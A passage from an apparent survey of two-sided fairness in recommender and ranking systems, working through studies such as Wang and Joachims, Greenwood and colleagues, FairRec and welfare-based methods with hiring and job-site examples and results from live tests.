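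Wang and Joachims prove that a ranking designed to be fair to one side can give a group on the other side zero utility, even when another ranking would give that group some. Their example has 18 candidates and three visible places that get equal attention.

Suppose employers search a hiring site for "accountant". Half are large firms, all of which need an auditor. The other half are small firms, of which 60% need a bookkeeper and 40% need a tax adviser. The pool has three men and three women in each speciality. Each man suits every employer who needs his speciality, and each woman suits 90% of the employers who need hers. The site has no way to identify what a particular employer needs, so it has to use the same ranking, or the same lottery over rankings, for everybody.

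A male auditor suits 50% of employers, a female auditor 45% and a male bookkeeper 30%. Sorting by relevance therefore fills the page with male auditors. Small firms see nobody suitable, and no employer sees a woman.

Proportional exposure gives women 47% of the attention, because their average relevance is 0.30 and the men's is 0.33. The most useful way to reach that share is to bring in female auditors, so the small firms still get no attention. A different definition of merit wouldn't help the small firms, since it would only change how male and female auditors divide the places.

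With the logarithm, Wang and Joachims's formula for fairness to viewers divides the places evenly between male auditors and male bookkeepers. Both kinds of firm benefit, but women get no places. Replacing the logarithm with any other curve doesn't change this for women, because each woman competes with slightly more relevant men in her own speciality.

| Rule | Large firms' utility (maximum 3) | Small firms' utility | Women's share of attention |
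|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by relevance | 3.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Proportional exposure for men and women | 2.86 | 0 | 47% |
| Fairness to viewers | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Both rules together | 1.43 | 0.86 | 47% |

With both rules, every group in the table gets something, although the small firms that need a tax adviser still see nobody suitable. Adding the rule for women leaves both kinds of firm 4.7% worse off than under fairness to viewers alone. The two rules are compatible in this case, and a group gets nothing only when the site leaves it out of the calculation. Wang and Joachims built an algorithm that applies both rules at once.

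The small firms and the women get nothing for different reasons. The small firms lose out because, as in the search for developers, the site lacks information about what each employer needs. The women would get no places even if the site had that information, because the cut-off turns a 10% disadvantage into total exclusion. If viewers gave some attention to every place on a longer page, every group would get something, though some might get very little.

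### The cost in film lists

The losses were small when Wang and Joachims tried the rules on their 100 films. Twenty of the films had black lead actors and 80 had white ones, and each list ranked 15 films drawn at random. The candidate rule was a one-sided version of proportional exposure that only stops the more relevant group from getting more than its share. They chose it because the two-sided rule sometimes has no solution, as with the hard pool of engineers.

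| Ranking | Viewer utility | Unfairness to films | Fairness to male and female viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sorting | 1.518 | 0.186 | 1.447 |
| Candidate fairness | 1.509 | 0 | 1.437 |
| Viewer fairness | 1.498 | 0.193 | 1.476 |
| Both | 1.489 | 0 | 1.466 |

Candidate fairness reduces viewer utility by 0.6%, viewer fairness reduces it by 1.3%, and the two together reduce it by 1.9%, the sum of their separate effects. Each rule alone is slightly worse for the other side than plain sorting, but the combined ranking is fairer than plain sorting to both sides. However, the viewers' tastes were invented, and the candidate rule compared only two large groups of films. A rule that protected each film individually would restrict the ranking much more.

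### A price for the worst-off viewer

Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, ask what determines how much fairness to one side harms the other. In their model, a site recommends one candidate item to each viewer and can treat every viewer differently. They measure a viewer's utility as a share of what she would get from her favourite item, and a candidate's utility as a share of what it would get if the site showed it to everybody.

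The site guarantees every candidate some minimum utility, then does the best it can for the worst-off viewer. Let *γ* be the strictness of the guarantee, from 0 (no guarantee) to 1 (the highest minimum that the site could give to all candidates at once). If *U*(*γ*) is the worst-off viewer's utility, the price of fairness is

Price = (*U*(0) − *U*(1)) / *U*(0)

With no guarantee, every viewer sees her favourite, so *U*(0) is 1 and the price is the share of her best possible utility that the worst-off viewer loses. This is a harsher measure than the one used for the six engineers, where proportional exposure reduced the average usefulness of a list by 0.4%.

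Their simplest example has two items, say adverts for a day-shift job and a night-shift job. Every job seeker values the shift she prefers at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. If half of them prefer nights, the site can show everyone her favourite, and each advert gets 90% of the utility it would get from being shown to everybody. No other arrangement is better for the worst-off advert, so the site can be fair to the adverts without making any job seeker worse off.

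If everyone prefers days, someone misses her first choice each time the night-shift advert is shown. Because all the job seekers value that advert equally, guaranteeing it a tenth of its possible utility means showing it to each of them a tenth of the time, and each then loses 8.9% of her utility. The strictest guarantee gives each advert half of the showings, and each job seeker loses 44%. If night work had almost no value to anyone, each percentage point guaranteed to the advert would take about a point from the job seekers.

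The loss to viewers doesn't shrink when an advert is unpopular, because the model measures each advert's utility relative to the most it could get. When all viewers have the same tastes, popularity cancels out of this comparison, so the strictest guarantee amounts to equal exposure for every advert.

### The effect of diverse tastes

Between these two cases, the price depends on how many job seekers prefer each shift.

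| Share who prefer the night shift | Price of fairness |
|---|---|
| 0% | 44% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 50% | 0% |

Greenwood and colleagues prove that the pattern holds for any number of items when there are two types of viewer who rank the items in exactly opposite orders. The loss to viewers falls as the smaller type grows towards half of the viewers. The proof uses the fact that, at the strictest guarantee, every item has the same scaled utility and the site never needs to show more than one item to both types. This leaves few enough unknowns to calculate the loss exactly.

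Under the theorem, fairness can still have a price when viewers are evenly split. Suppose a third job, an evening shift, is everybody's second choice, with a value of 0.5. If half the viewers prefer days and half prefer nights, the price of fairness is 21%, because somebody has to see the evening job although nobody likes it best. If everyone preferred days, the price would be 44%. Opposite tastes remove the price of showing jobs that somebody loves, but not of showing jobs that everyone finds mediocre.

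Real viewers rarely have exactly opposite tastes, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Why a new viewer may get what nobody wants

So far, the site in the model knows everyone's tastes. But it has to guess a new viewer's tastes, and a natural guess is the average of the existing viewers' tastes. Greenwood and colleagues show that this guess can make the new viewer seem to lose the least from being shown an unwanted item.

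Suppose 40% of a job site's users are nurses, 40% are engineers and 20% are new. Nurses value a nursing job at 1, a data-entry job at 0.2 and an engineering job at 0.1. Engineers value an engineering job at 1, a data-entry job at 0.2 and a nursing job at 0.1. Half of the new users are really nurses and half are engineers, but the site estimates that each would value nursing and engineering jobs at 0.55 each and data-entry jobs at 0.2.

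Under the strictest guarantee, the site has to give 48% of all showings to the data-entry job. Each showing seems to waste a value of 1 if the viewer is a known nurse but only 0.55 if the viewer is a new user. The site therefore always shows new users the data-entry job, and shows it to known nurses and engineers about a third of the time.

| New user's real utility, as a share of her best | Site knows her tastes | Site guesses her tastes |
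|---|---|---|
| No guarantee to jobs | 100% | 55% |
| Strictest guarantee to jobs | 62% | 20% |

The 55% figure is based on the site tossing a coin between the nursing and engineering jobs when there is no guarantee. The new user then loses 45% of the utility she would have if the site knew her tastes. With the guarantee, she loses 68%. Greenwood and colleagues call this loss the price of misestimation. They prove that in this kind of market it need never exceed 50% without a guarantee, but can come arbitrarily close to 100% with one. They assume that each known type makes up more than 1/*n* of the viewers, where *n* is the number of items.

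This happens even though the model's objective is to protect the worst-off viewer. In the example, the guarantee to the jobs leaves the site no other choice, and the site estimates that the new user gets 36% of her best utility when she really gets 20%. A site could avoid much of the harm by asking new users what work they do before counting them towards a guarantee.

### Recommending papers to researchers

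To see how often these problems arise, Greenwood and colleagues built a recommender for arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The candidates were 14,307 computer science papers from 2020, and the viewers were 20,512 authors who had posted papers both that year and earlier. The system compared the wording of a new paper's abstract with the abstracts of an author's earlier papers and used the closest match to estimate the new paper's relevance to that author. The scores were a reasonable guide to interest, averaging 0.124 when the author later cited the paper and 0.041 when the author didn't.

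Without any guarantee, the system gave more than 47% of papers, on average, less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any reader, even when there were as many readers as papers.

The researchers then drew samples of 200 papers and 500 authors and raised the guarantee in 50 steps. Up to about 90% of the best possible guarantee, the worst-off reader lost little on average. Beyond that, the loss grew steeply. One likely reason is that the strictest guarantee forces every paper's scaled utility to be equal, which leaves the system almost no freedom in matching papers to readers. Accepting 90% restores some of that freedom, so a platform may cause most of the loss to readers by insisting on the last tenth.

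To test the effect of diverse tastes, the researchers sorted the authors into 41 clusters with similar interests and drew readers from one cluster at a time. The cost was higher than with a random mix of readers, as the theorem predicts. This result also held in smaller experiments with other measures of fairness, and when papers benefited equally from any reader.

The worst case for new viewers did not appear. When the system treated 10% of the authors as if it knew nothing about them, the worst-off got poor recommendations even with no guarantee to papers. Adding a guarantee barely lowered their utility further, but it did lower the utility they would have had if the system had known their tastes, so the gap between the two shrank. With two other measures of fairness, the utility lost by not knowing their tastes seemed to rise when the guarantee was close to its maximum.

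The test is useful because it uses real papers and authors, but similar wording is only a proxy for what a reader would value. The test also recommends one paper at a time, while most sites show a list.

### The cost of longer lists

Seputis, Timans and Verma report in *Equity by Design?* (first posted in February 2026) that guaranteeing every provider a minimum number of showings hurts viewers more when they see ten items instead of one. Each provider had one item in their tests, which used films rated by 943 people, 10,000 Amazon customers and 10,000 products, and an artificial market with 1,000 of each.

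With one item per viewer, the average viewer lost almost nothing as the guarantee rose. With ten items and the strictest guarantee, she lost 15% to 25%, depending on the dataset. Seputis and colleagues explain that each viewer has only one best match, so the other nine places go to items she likes less. Moving exposure towards neglected providers causes a loss in each of those places, and the losses add up.

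The result for showing each viewer one item may look better than it should. The film data had 1,680 films and 943 viewers, so some films must go unseen. The highest minimum exposure that the site can guarantee to every film is then zero, and the fairness rule has no effect. If the test used the full dataset, that is why fairness to films didn't make the results worse for viewers. The other two datasets are better evidence because they had enough viewers to show every item once.

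Seputis and colleagues also divided the viewers into groups, such as fans of the same genre. When the system was optimised only for the average viewer or the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups got recommendations that were 20% to 40% less relevant than those of advantaged groups. To narrow the gap, they minimised the average loss among the worst-off groups, a measure called conditional value at risk that is used in finance for the risk of large losses. The gap shrank, with little loss for the other groups.

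The third part of the test covered the platform's interests. In simulated shopping where popular items could sell out, guarantees of about 30% to 60% of the maximum often increased the share of stock sold, because they steered buyers away from items that were about to run out. A separate rule required the recommendations to reach a minimum sales value. Moderate minimums raised simulated sales, but strict ones made the recommendations so much less relevant that simulated buyers bought less.

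The sales figures are weak evidence for real shops. Seputis and colleagues assumed that less popular items were worth more, so their setup tends to increase sales value when neglected items are shown. They acknowledge this, and that they ignored position bias. In a real list of ten, a site could put the less relevant items near the bottom. This would harm viewers less, but those items would also get less attention than the number of times they are shown suggests.

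### Who bears the cost

The size of the worst-off viewer's loss doesn't identify which viewers lose. In the shift example with 10% of job seekers preferring nights, the minority loses nothing because they see the night-shift advert every time. That doesn't give the advert enough showings, so the majority has to see it a third of the time. Greenwood and colleagues prove that when two types of viewer have opposite preferences, the larger type loses at least as much as the smaller.

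Wang and Joachims found almost the reverse with films. Women were 40% of the viewers, and the rankings that maximised only utility or only candidate fairness served them worse relative to men than the combined ranking did. The gap between men and women also widened as their tastes moved apart. The two results differ because Greenwood and colleagues let the site give each viewer her own recommendation, while Wang and Joachims use one lottery for everybody. Diverse tastes are an advantage when a site can match recommendations to each viewer's tastes, but otherwise the majority's tastes determine the list.

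Even when the site can personalise, it has to decide which viewers will see results that suit them less. In *Who Pays?*, Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022) discuss methods that look for viewers with varied tastes and show them more of the protected group's items than other viewers see. This reduces the total loss to viewers, since flexible viewers give up less, but it also means that they make the sacrifice on everyone else's behalf.

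In the earlier example, Ana's relevance is 0.8 to the bank and 0.5 to the hospital, and Ben's is 0.3 to the bank and 0.4 to the hospital. Each employer sees one name. Under the strictest guarantee in Greenwood and colleagues' model, the hospital always sees Ben and the bank sees Ana 96% of the time. Ben is shown mostly to the hospital because his relevance there is closer to Ana's, so the hospital loses 20% of its best possible utility while the bank loses less than 3%.

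The hospital could avoid its loss by appearing less interested in people like Ben than it is. If it ignored them until the site estimated Ben's relevance to the hospital at 0.1, the site would always show it Ana. The bank would then see Ben 73% of the time and lose 46% of its best utility. Ben would also be worse off, because the site would show him mainly to an employer that is less likely to want him, and his expected number of suitable viewers would fall by almost half.

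Economists who study allocation call a person bossy if she can misreport her preferences in a way that changes what others get but not what she gets. Farastu and colleagues extend the idea to recommenders, where a false profile usually makes a person's own recommendations worse. She still gains from a false profile if it worsens her recommendations less than the fairness adjustment it avoids would, for example by 4% instead of 10%. Other viewers then make up the difference if the site keeps the total amount of fairness fixed; otherwise, the candidates get less.

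*Who Pays?* is a position paper and reports no cases of this happening. Most viewers don't know which fairness rules a site uses, and few would spend months clicking on things they don't like to avoid a small loss. An employer that uses a site every day has more reason to try, and could easily do so by adding narrow requirements to its searches.

Farastu and colleagues consider several remedies:

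- The site could stop personalising fairness. This is hard, because a model that learns people's tastes also learns how they respond to the protected group's items.
- Every viewer could contribute a minimum, such as one candidate from the protected group in every list. Viewers may learn to skip that candidate if she is always less relevant than the others.
- The site could cap how much any viewer loses. Pretending would still work, but it could shift only a limited cost onto each of the others.

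The cited methods for capping viewers' losses calculate all recommendations at once, but real sites serve people as they arrive, so a viewer's loss depends partly on who came before her.

The number of viewers who lose out also matters. In private correspondence that Greenwood and colleagues cite, Jon Kleinberg and Michela Meister work out what proportion of viewers, in the worst case, suffer a given level of loss under the strictest guarantee to candidates. In the example of the nurses and engineers, the new users lose 80% of their best utility and everyone else loses 28%. A site that reports only the worst-off viewer's loss would report the same 80% even if there were just one new user.

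### When recruiters want the same few people

Recruiters searching for the same job usually look for the same skills and experience, so by the theorem on diverse tastes, fairness to candidates should make the results much worse for recruiters. But the recruiters' agreement matters far less if the candidates are nearly equal.

Suppose all recruiters agree on the relevance of the six engineers and each recruiter sees only one name. The strictest guarantee shows each engineer a sixth of the time. In the original pool, where relevance runs from 0.80 to 0.75, every recruiter then loses 3% of her best possible utility. In the hard pool, she loses 49%. Relaxing the guarantee to 90% of its maximum reduces the loss in the hard pool only to 44%, because with identical tastes the loss grows in proportion to the guarantee. Greenwood and colleagues found that, with research papers, the guarantee could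 be raised over some range with little loss to readers, but this depended on readers wanting different things.

LinkedIn's live test of minimum shares for each gender left recruiters' messages and positive replies almost unchanged, which is consistent with little loss to viewers in ordinary searches. But the minimums protected two large groups over long lists and guaranteed nothing to individual candidates.

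Greenwood and colleagues advise against applying guarantees separately to parts of a market, because a part is likely to have more uniform tastes than the whole. A hiring rule that applies to each search separately does this. If the bank and the hospital each had to divide their showings equally between Ana and Ben, the bank would lose 31% and the hospital 10%. Under the joint guarantee, the larger loss is the hospital's 20%. Each candidate also does better, getting 59% of the utility they would get if both employers always saw them, instead of 50%.

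A joint guarantee is safest when it covers each candidate, because one that covers only the average for women could leave women engineers at the bottom of searches for engineers. Employers who search for the same job title, such as "software engineer", may also want different experience, and the site can use that difference only if it knows about it. A small firm hiring for the first time is in the same position as the new viewer, and might see the applicants whom established recruiters pass over.

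The case for spreading attention is also stronger in hiring than in recommending songs or papers, because an engineer can normally accept only one job, while any number of people can listen to the same song. If twenty recruiters see the same engineer first, at least nineteen of them will have to hire somebody else. The usual formula for viewer utility counts her full relevance to all twenty, so it overstates what recruiters lose when some of them see the second-best engineer instead. The closest parallel is the simulated shops in which popular items sold out, where moderate guarantees often increased the share of stock sold. None of these studies tested whether such guarantees would also help recruiters fill more vacancies.

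## Methods that build one ranking fair to both sides

A site that promises attention to neglected candidates still has to decide which viewers will see them. Most methods for this take relevance scores from an existing model and change only how the lists are chosen. Some guarantee every candidate a minimum number of showings and limit how unevenly the resulting loss of utility is spread among viewers. Others choose the most useful lists that satisfy a set of fairness rules. A third approach adds up the utilities of viewers and candidates, giving the most weight to those with the least utility.

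### A guaranteed minimum for every candidate

Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) compare the minimum exposure that *FairRec* guarantees to a minimum wage, which protects the worst-paid without making incomes equal. They don't require equal exposure because they think it could make recommendations much worse and give candidates less reason to improve.

With *m* viewers, lists of *k* places and *n* candidates, a site has *mk* places in total, so the most it can guarantee every candidate is *mk*/*n* places, rounded down. Economists call this the maximin share. Viewers get a weaker form of envy-freeness, in which a viewer may prefer another viewer's list to her own only if removing the best candidate from that list would end her envy.

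Suppose a site has three adverts and shows two of them to each of three job seekers. The job seekers' relevance scores are as follows.

| Job seeker | Clinic | School | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Omar | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Ruth | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Sorting by relevance shows everyone the clinic and school adverts, so nobody sees the warehouse advert. There are six places for three adverts, so the site can promise each advert two showings. FairRec makes two copies of each advert and lets the job seekers take turns, in an arbitrary order. On her turn, each job seeker gets the most relevant advert that she doesn't already have and that still has a copy left.

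1. Ines and Omar take the two copies of the clinic advert, so Ruth takes the school.
2. Ines takes the last copy of the school advert, which leaves only the warehouse for Omar and Ruth.

Each advert now reaches two people. Ines gets the list she would have had anyway, while Omar's utility falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and Ruth's from 1.2 to 0.8, a loss of a third for each. Omar envies Ines because her list would be worth 1.5 to him. Without the clinic, it would be worth only 0.7 to him, less than his own list, so the result meets the rule.

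The order of turns matters. If Ruth goes first and Ines last, Ines gets the school and the warehouse, and her utility is 0.7 instead of 1.5. The rule allows this too. A site that recalculates its lists every day could shuffle the order so that the same people don't always go last.

*Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, 2022) extends the method so that a site can promise only a fraction of the maximin share. If the site promises half, there is one copy of each advert, so Ines takes the clinic, Omar the school and Ruth the warehouse. A second phase then lifts the limit on copies, and each person fills their other place with the best advert they don't already have. Ines and Omar get their ideal lists. Ruth gets the clinic and the warehouse, which are worth 1.0 to her, compared with 1.2 for her ideal list. Total utility falls by 5%, compared with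 21% under the full promise.

FairRec guarantees every candidate at least one showing, but a few may not reach the promised number. No viewer can be shown the same candidate twice, so the turns can stop when the only copies left are of candidates the next viewer already has. The number of candidates who fall short of the full promise is at most *k*, the length of each list, and Biswas and colleagues prove that this limit falls as the promised number is reduced. In their data on 855 New York businesses, with lists of 20, at most 20 businesses could get less than the full promise and at most about 10 could get less than half of it.

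The researchers tested FairRec on customers' Google reviews of these businesses and on the listening records of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. With ordinary lists of 20, the less visible half of the businesses got 5% or 32% of all exposure, depending on how the researchers estimated relevance. The less visible half of the artists got 11%. FairRec spread exposure about as evenly as random recommendations would, while viewers' utility stayed close to that of ordinary sorting. Candidates lost up to 20% of their previous exposure on average, and most of this loss fell on the popular ones.

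The music result is less impressive than it sounds, because the Last.fm data had 17,632 artists for those 1,892 listeners, so the full guarantee was only two listeners per artist. The method also ignores position bias, so a site could meet the guarantee by putting neglected candidates at the bottom of every list.

### Fairness rules as constraints

The algorithm that Wang and Joachims used for their combined film rankings works in two steps. The first step finds a table of placement probabilities, like the one that Singh and Joachims used for the six engineers. The table maximises the formula for fairness to viewers, on the condition that each candidate group's exposure is proportional to its relevance. Standard software can find the best table because the formula is concave and the condition uses only weighted sums of the probabilities.

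The second step turns the table into a lottery over lists. Many lotteries can produce the same table, and some are better for viewers. Suppose a page shows two names from a pool of two website developers, A1 and A2, and two app developers, B1 and B2. If the site shows A1 followed by A2 in half of all searches and B1 followed by B2 in the other half, each employer has an even chance of seeing nobody suitable. If it instead alternates between A1 followed by B2 and B1 followed by A2, every candidate has the same chance of each place as before, but every employer sees one suitable person.

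Wang and Joachims's algorithm looks for lotteries of the second kind. It picks a list that the table allows, swaps pairs of candidates if this makes the list more varied, and gives the list as much probability as the table permits. It then subtracts this probability from the table and repeats until nothing is left. In the film test, choosing lists for variety made almost no difference to the diversity score, which was 1.0443, compared with 1.0442 when the algorithm picked any list that the table allowed.

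Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided Marketplaces*, designed a method for sites like their employer, LinkedIn, where the same member can be a viewer and a candidate. They want groups such as men and women to get similar utility in both roles. A candidate's utility builds up over many searches, and recent searches count for more:

Candidate's utility at time *T* = Σ *ρ*^(*T* − *t*) × (utility from the search at time *t*)

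Here *ρ* is a discount rate of at most 1. The site then solves a linear programme that maximises the searcher's utility while keeping the groups' gains as candidates equal.

Solving a programme for every search would take too long on a large site. Basu and colleagues solve it occasionally and store only its dual variables, one number for each place and one for each fairness rule. When somebody searches, the site subtracts these numbers from the candidates' scores and fills the places from the result.

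They tested this on a simulated network of 1,000 members with lists of 20 suggested contacts. Without any adjustment, one group received 71% of the utility that members gained as candidates. Solving the programme in full reduced this share to 53%. The shortcut reduced it to 54% or 55% when the site updated the prices every 50 steps, and to 52% when it updated them every 20. The balance between the groups as viewers hardly changed.

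They didn't run the part of the method that protects viewers. They argue that a company already has commercial reasons to improve results for any group it serves badly. Audits of recommenders that found worse results for women and older users give some reason to doubt this.

The rule for viewers also has a flaw as written. It aims for a target that keeps the groups' running totals of utility level, instead of aiming to give the searcher a useful list. Suppose the totals are 100 for men and 98 for women, and there is no discount. The target for the next man who searches is then −2. No list has negative utility, so the programme would give him the least useful list that the other rules allow. Men could be ahead only because they search more often. Basu and colleagues say that a site may choose a different target, and it would have to do so to avoid this problem.

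### Adding up the utilities of both sides

*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) criticises methods that trade total utility against a measure of inequality, mainly because they can make some people worse off without helping anybody. It instead compares rankings by their generalised Lorenz curves, which show the running total of people's utilities, added from lowest to highest. The table shows four rankings for the same five viewers.

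| Ranking | Utilities, worst-off first | Generalised Lorenz curve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 1, 3, 6, 11, 20 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 |

One ranking dominates another if its curve is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. B dominates A because the two have the same total, but B gives more of it to the worse-off. A dominates C, although C is perfectly equal and so has the best possible Gini index. The curves of B and D cross, so neither dominates. Do and colleagues call a ranking fair if the site can't improve one side's curve without lowering the other side's curve somewhere.

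To find such a ranking, they maximise a welfare function:

Welfare = (1 − *λ*) × Σ *ψ*(viewer's utility, *α*₁) + *λ* × Σ *ψ*(candidate's exposure, *α*₂)

The function *ψ*(*x*, *α*) is *x*^*α* when *α* is positive, the logarithm of *x* when *α* is 0, and −*x*^*α* when *α* is negative. Both values of *α* must be below 1, which makes *ψ* concave. Lower values put more emphasis on the worst-off. The weight *λ* sets how much candidates count.

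The ranking with the highest welfare is never dominated, and A and B show why. Moving one unit of utility from the best-off viewer in A to each of the three worst-off turns A into B. With the logarithm, welfare rises with the product of the five utilities, which goes from 270 to 480, then 630, then 720. Each move raises welfare because a unit adds more to welfare when it goes to someone who has less. Any dominating ranking can be reached from the one it dominates by moves like these, by giving people more, or by both, and giving people more also raises welfare. If another ranking dominated the one with the highest welfare, its welfare would be even higher, which is impossible.

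This definition of fairness excludes wasteful rankings but still allows many different ones. The logarithm puts B above D, with products of 720 and 243, while *α* = −5 puts D above B. A site that gave candidates a tiny weight would also get a fair ranking by this definition, even if it hardly differed from sorting. Do and colleagues leave the choice of weights to the site's operator.

In each round, the algorithm works out how much welfare would rise if each viewer or candidate were slightly better off, adjusts the relevance scores accordingly, sorts every viewer's list and mixes the new lists into the lottery. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* uses running totals to extend this to viewers who arrive one at a time, and welfare approaches the best possible as visits accumulate. The proof assumes that the mix of viewers stays the same and that the site knows their preferences.

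### How proportional exposure can make exposure less equal

Do and colleagues prove that giving candidates exposure in proportion to their total relevance can be worse for viewers than the welfare method and also spread exposure less equally. The same thing happens in a small example. Suppose there are five adverts and 35 job seekers, seven in each of five trades, and each job seeker sees one advert. Four of the adverts each have a relevance of 1 to one trade and 0 to everybody else. The fifth, for a clerk, has a relevance of 1 to the seven clerks and 0.5 to the other 28 people.

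Sorting shows each person the advert for her own trade, which is her best option, and every advert reaches seven people, so welfare is at its maximum whatever the weights. But the clerk's job has a total relevance of 21 and the others have 7 each, so under the proportional rule the clerk's job must reach 15 people and the others five each. Eight job seekers then see a job that suits them half as well, total utility falls by 11%, and exposure becomes unequal.

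As the number of specialist trades grows, viewers' total utility in this example falls towards five sixths of what the welfare method gives, the same limit that Do and colleagues prove. The clerk's job does suit more people, as its employer could point out, but most of them have a better option, and total relevance doesn't take that into account.

In Last.fm data on 1,900 listeners and the 2,500 most popular artists, at least one welfare ranking also dominated a proportional one for both listeners and artists. When the researchers limited inequality to a Gini index of 0.5, the welfare method gave listeners more total utility than proportional exposure, equal exposure or FairRec. When they measured inequality by the standard deviation instead, equal exposure did better, because their version of it directly targets that measure. FairRec served the worst-off quarter of listeners about as well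 as the welfare method did, and the welfare method's advantage came from better-served listeners.

### Re-ranking with simpler rules

Other methods reorder finished lists by simpler rules, without guaranteeing the best possible result. *TFROM* (2021) handles providers who each have several items. It compares providers as groups of items and viewers as individuals. One version calculates all the lists together, and another handles viewers who arrive one at a time. On three datasets, it lost only a little quality.

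*A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024) extends an earlier method, CPFair. The method reorders each list to improve a single score that combines accuracy with the gap between active and less active viewers and the gap between popular items and the rest. Over 32 combinations of datasets and recommendation models, the average accuracy score was 0.2832 before reordering, 0.2756 when the method protected only items, and 0.2868 when it protected both viewers and items.

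That small gain in accuracy is possible only because the original scores were imperfect, since no ranking is more accurate than one sorted by correct scores. It might not appear with a better model. The gain probably came from protecting viewers, because doing that alone also raised accuracy, though it made the results much less fair to items. These groups are also based on people's behaviour on the site, so the results don't show how the method would treat women and men.

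### When both sides have to agree

Hiring, unlike recommending songs, requires both sides to agree. For such cases, Do and colleagues define a person's utility as what she gains from the list she sees plus what she gains from appearing in other people's lists. They also prove that requiring this combined utility to be strictly equal for everyone can leave everyone with none.

For example, suppose a site for freelancers shows each member one name. Its members live in two distant cities, each with one photographer and two stylists. The photographer could work with either stylist in her city, but nobody can work with anyone in the other city. Every job the photographer gets is also a job for one of the stylists, so her utility always equals the sum of theirs. If the site shows both stylists the photographer, and shows her each stylist half the time, her utility is 3 and theirs is 1.5 each. The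 three can be equal only if they all get zero, which would happen if the site showed everyone people in the other city.

A site would hardly go that far, but a strong preference for the worst-off can also greatly reduce total utility. Do and colleagues built a system to suggest mutual connections among 13,000 Twitter users who each had at least 20 mutual followers. They compared rankings that maximise total utility with rankings that use *α* = −5. The combined utility of the worst-off tenth rose from 120 to 280, while everyone's total fell from about 17,000 to 6,400, a loss of about 66 units for each unit that tenth gained. Neither ranking Lorenz-dominates the other, so comparing their Lorenz curves doesn't show whether the gain was worth the loss. With milder settings that kept the total within 20% of its maximum, the welfare method gave the worse-off half of users more utility than a penalty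 on inequality did.

Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, model the two decisions separately. Suppose a worker would apply to a certain firm with probability 0.5 if she looked at its entry, and the firm would approach her with probability 0.4 if it looked at hers. If each is at the top of the other's list, the chance of a match is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. If each is in second place, where 63% of viewers look, the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.63 × 0.4 × 0.63, or about 0.08. Because the value of a place in one list depends on the other list, the optimization problem is no longer convex, and software can no longer be relied on to find the best answer.

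Tomita and Yokoyama improve the lists on one side while holding the other side's fixed, then switch. When they maximised the number of matches, many people envied the places that others held in people's lists. When they instead maximised the product of people's utilities, the Nash method that Saito and Joachims use for candidates alone, envy fell close to zero and the number of matches remained competitive. A parameter lets the site choose any balance between these two objectives. The researchers tested the method on artificial data, records from a Japanese dating platform and a speed-dating experiment, but not on hiring.

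### What the methods need to know

All these methods need a relevance score for every pair of viewer and candidate, and platforms rarely have reliable ones. The Google data contains 25,686 reviews for about 9.6 million possible pairs of customers and businesses, so at least 99.7% of the scores are for pairs in which the customer has not reviewed the business. Do and colleagues treated their estimated scores as the truth when they compared methods. They acknowledge that a real site has only signals such as clicks and likes, and that their method requires one person's utility to be comparable with another's.

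Wrong scores affect the methods differently. FairRec counts showings, so if the site has misjudged who would like to work at the warehouse, the job is still shown to two people, though they may be the wrong two. Under a proportional rule, errors in the scores change how much exposure candidates get. When Wang and Joachims deliberately distorted the relevance of films with black lead actors, those films' exposure changed roughly in proportion under the rule, while rankings without it magnified the distortion. Biswas and colleagues object that if the scores already favour popular candidates, exposure in proportion to them will repeat the bias.

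Many of the methods also need every viewer's preferences at once, although viewers arrive over time. Seputis and colleagues, who added the platform's own sales to the problem, present their algorithms as tools for studying the trade-offs and don't claim that a real site could use them unchanged.

### A test on a live job site

*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes a live test of a much simpler method, which needs only the site's existing scores and counts of recent activity. The test ran on Wantedly Visit, a job site where recruiters see a list of people for each vacancy and can message them. The site used to sort people by the chance that the recruiter would write and the person would reply. People with very few recent matches were much more likely to stop using the site, while extra matches made little difference to those who already had several.

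The new rule raises the score *s* of anyone who has recently received fewer than three messages, provided *s* is above a cut-off:

New score = *s* + *β* × *γ*^*n*

Here *β* sets the size of the boost, *n* is the number of times the person has already appeared near the top of recruiters' lists, and *γ* shrinks the boost as *n* grows. If *γ* is 0.5, each appearance halves the boost. The shrinking boost stops the site from sending every recruiter to the same neglected person.

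For four weeks in November and December 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw the adjusted lists and about 3,000 saw the old ones. The odds that a job seeker stopped using the site were 4.3% lower among those visible to the first group (*p* = 0.128), and the number of matches was 5.4% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Companies were no more likely to leave.

The test may have understated the effect, because just over half of the job seekers appeared in the lists of both groups of recruiters. Among those who were shown to only one group, the odds of leaving were 5.2% lower, but this sample was smaller and the result even less certain. The estimated benefit was largest for people no recruiter had seen in the previous four weeks, as the designers had hoped, but this too could be chance.

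Ute and colleagues say that they aimed to keep users and that the rule isn't a formal standard of fairness. It helps neglected people for a commercial reason, since neglected people leave the site. The cut-off limits this help to people whom the model already rates fairly well, so someone whom it badly underrates gets no boost, however long she has waited for a message.

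## From a place on the list to a job offer

Moving a neglected job seeker up the list helps her only if somebody then picks her. Exposure measures add up the attention each candidate gets, as if attention led to messages, interviews and offers at the same rate for everyone.

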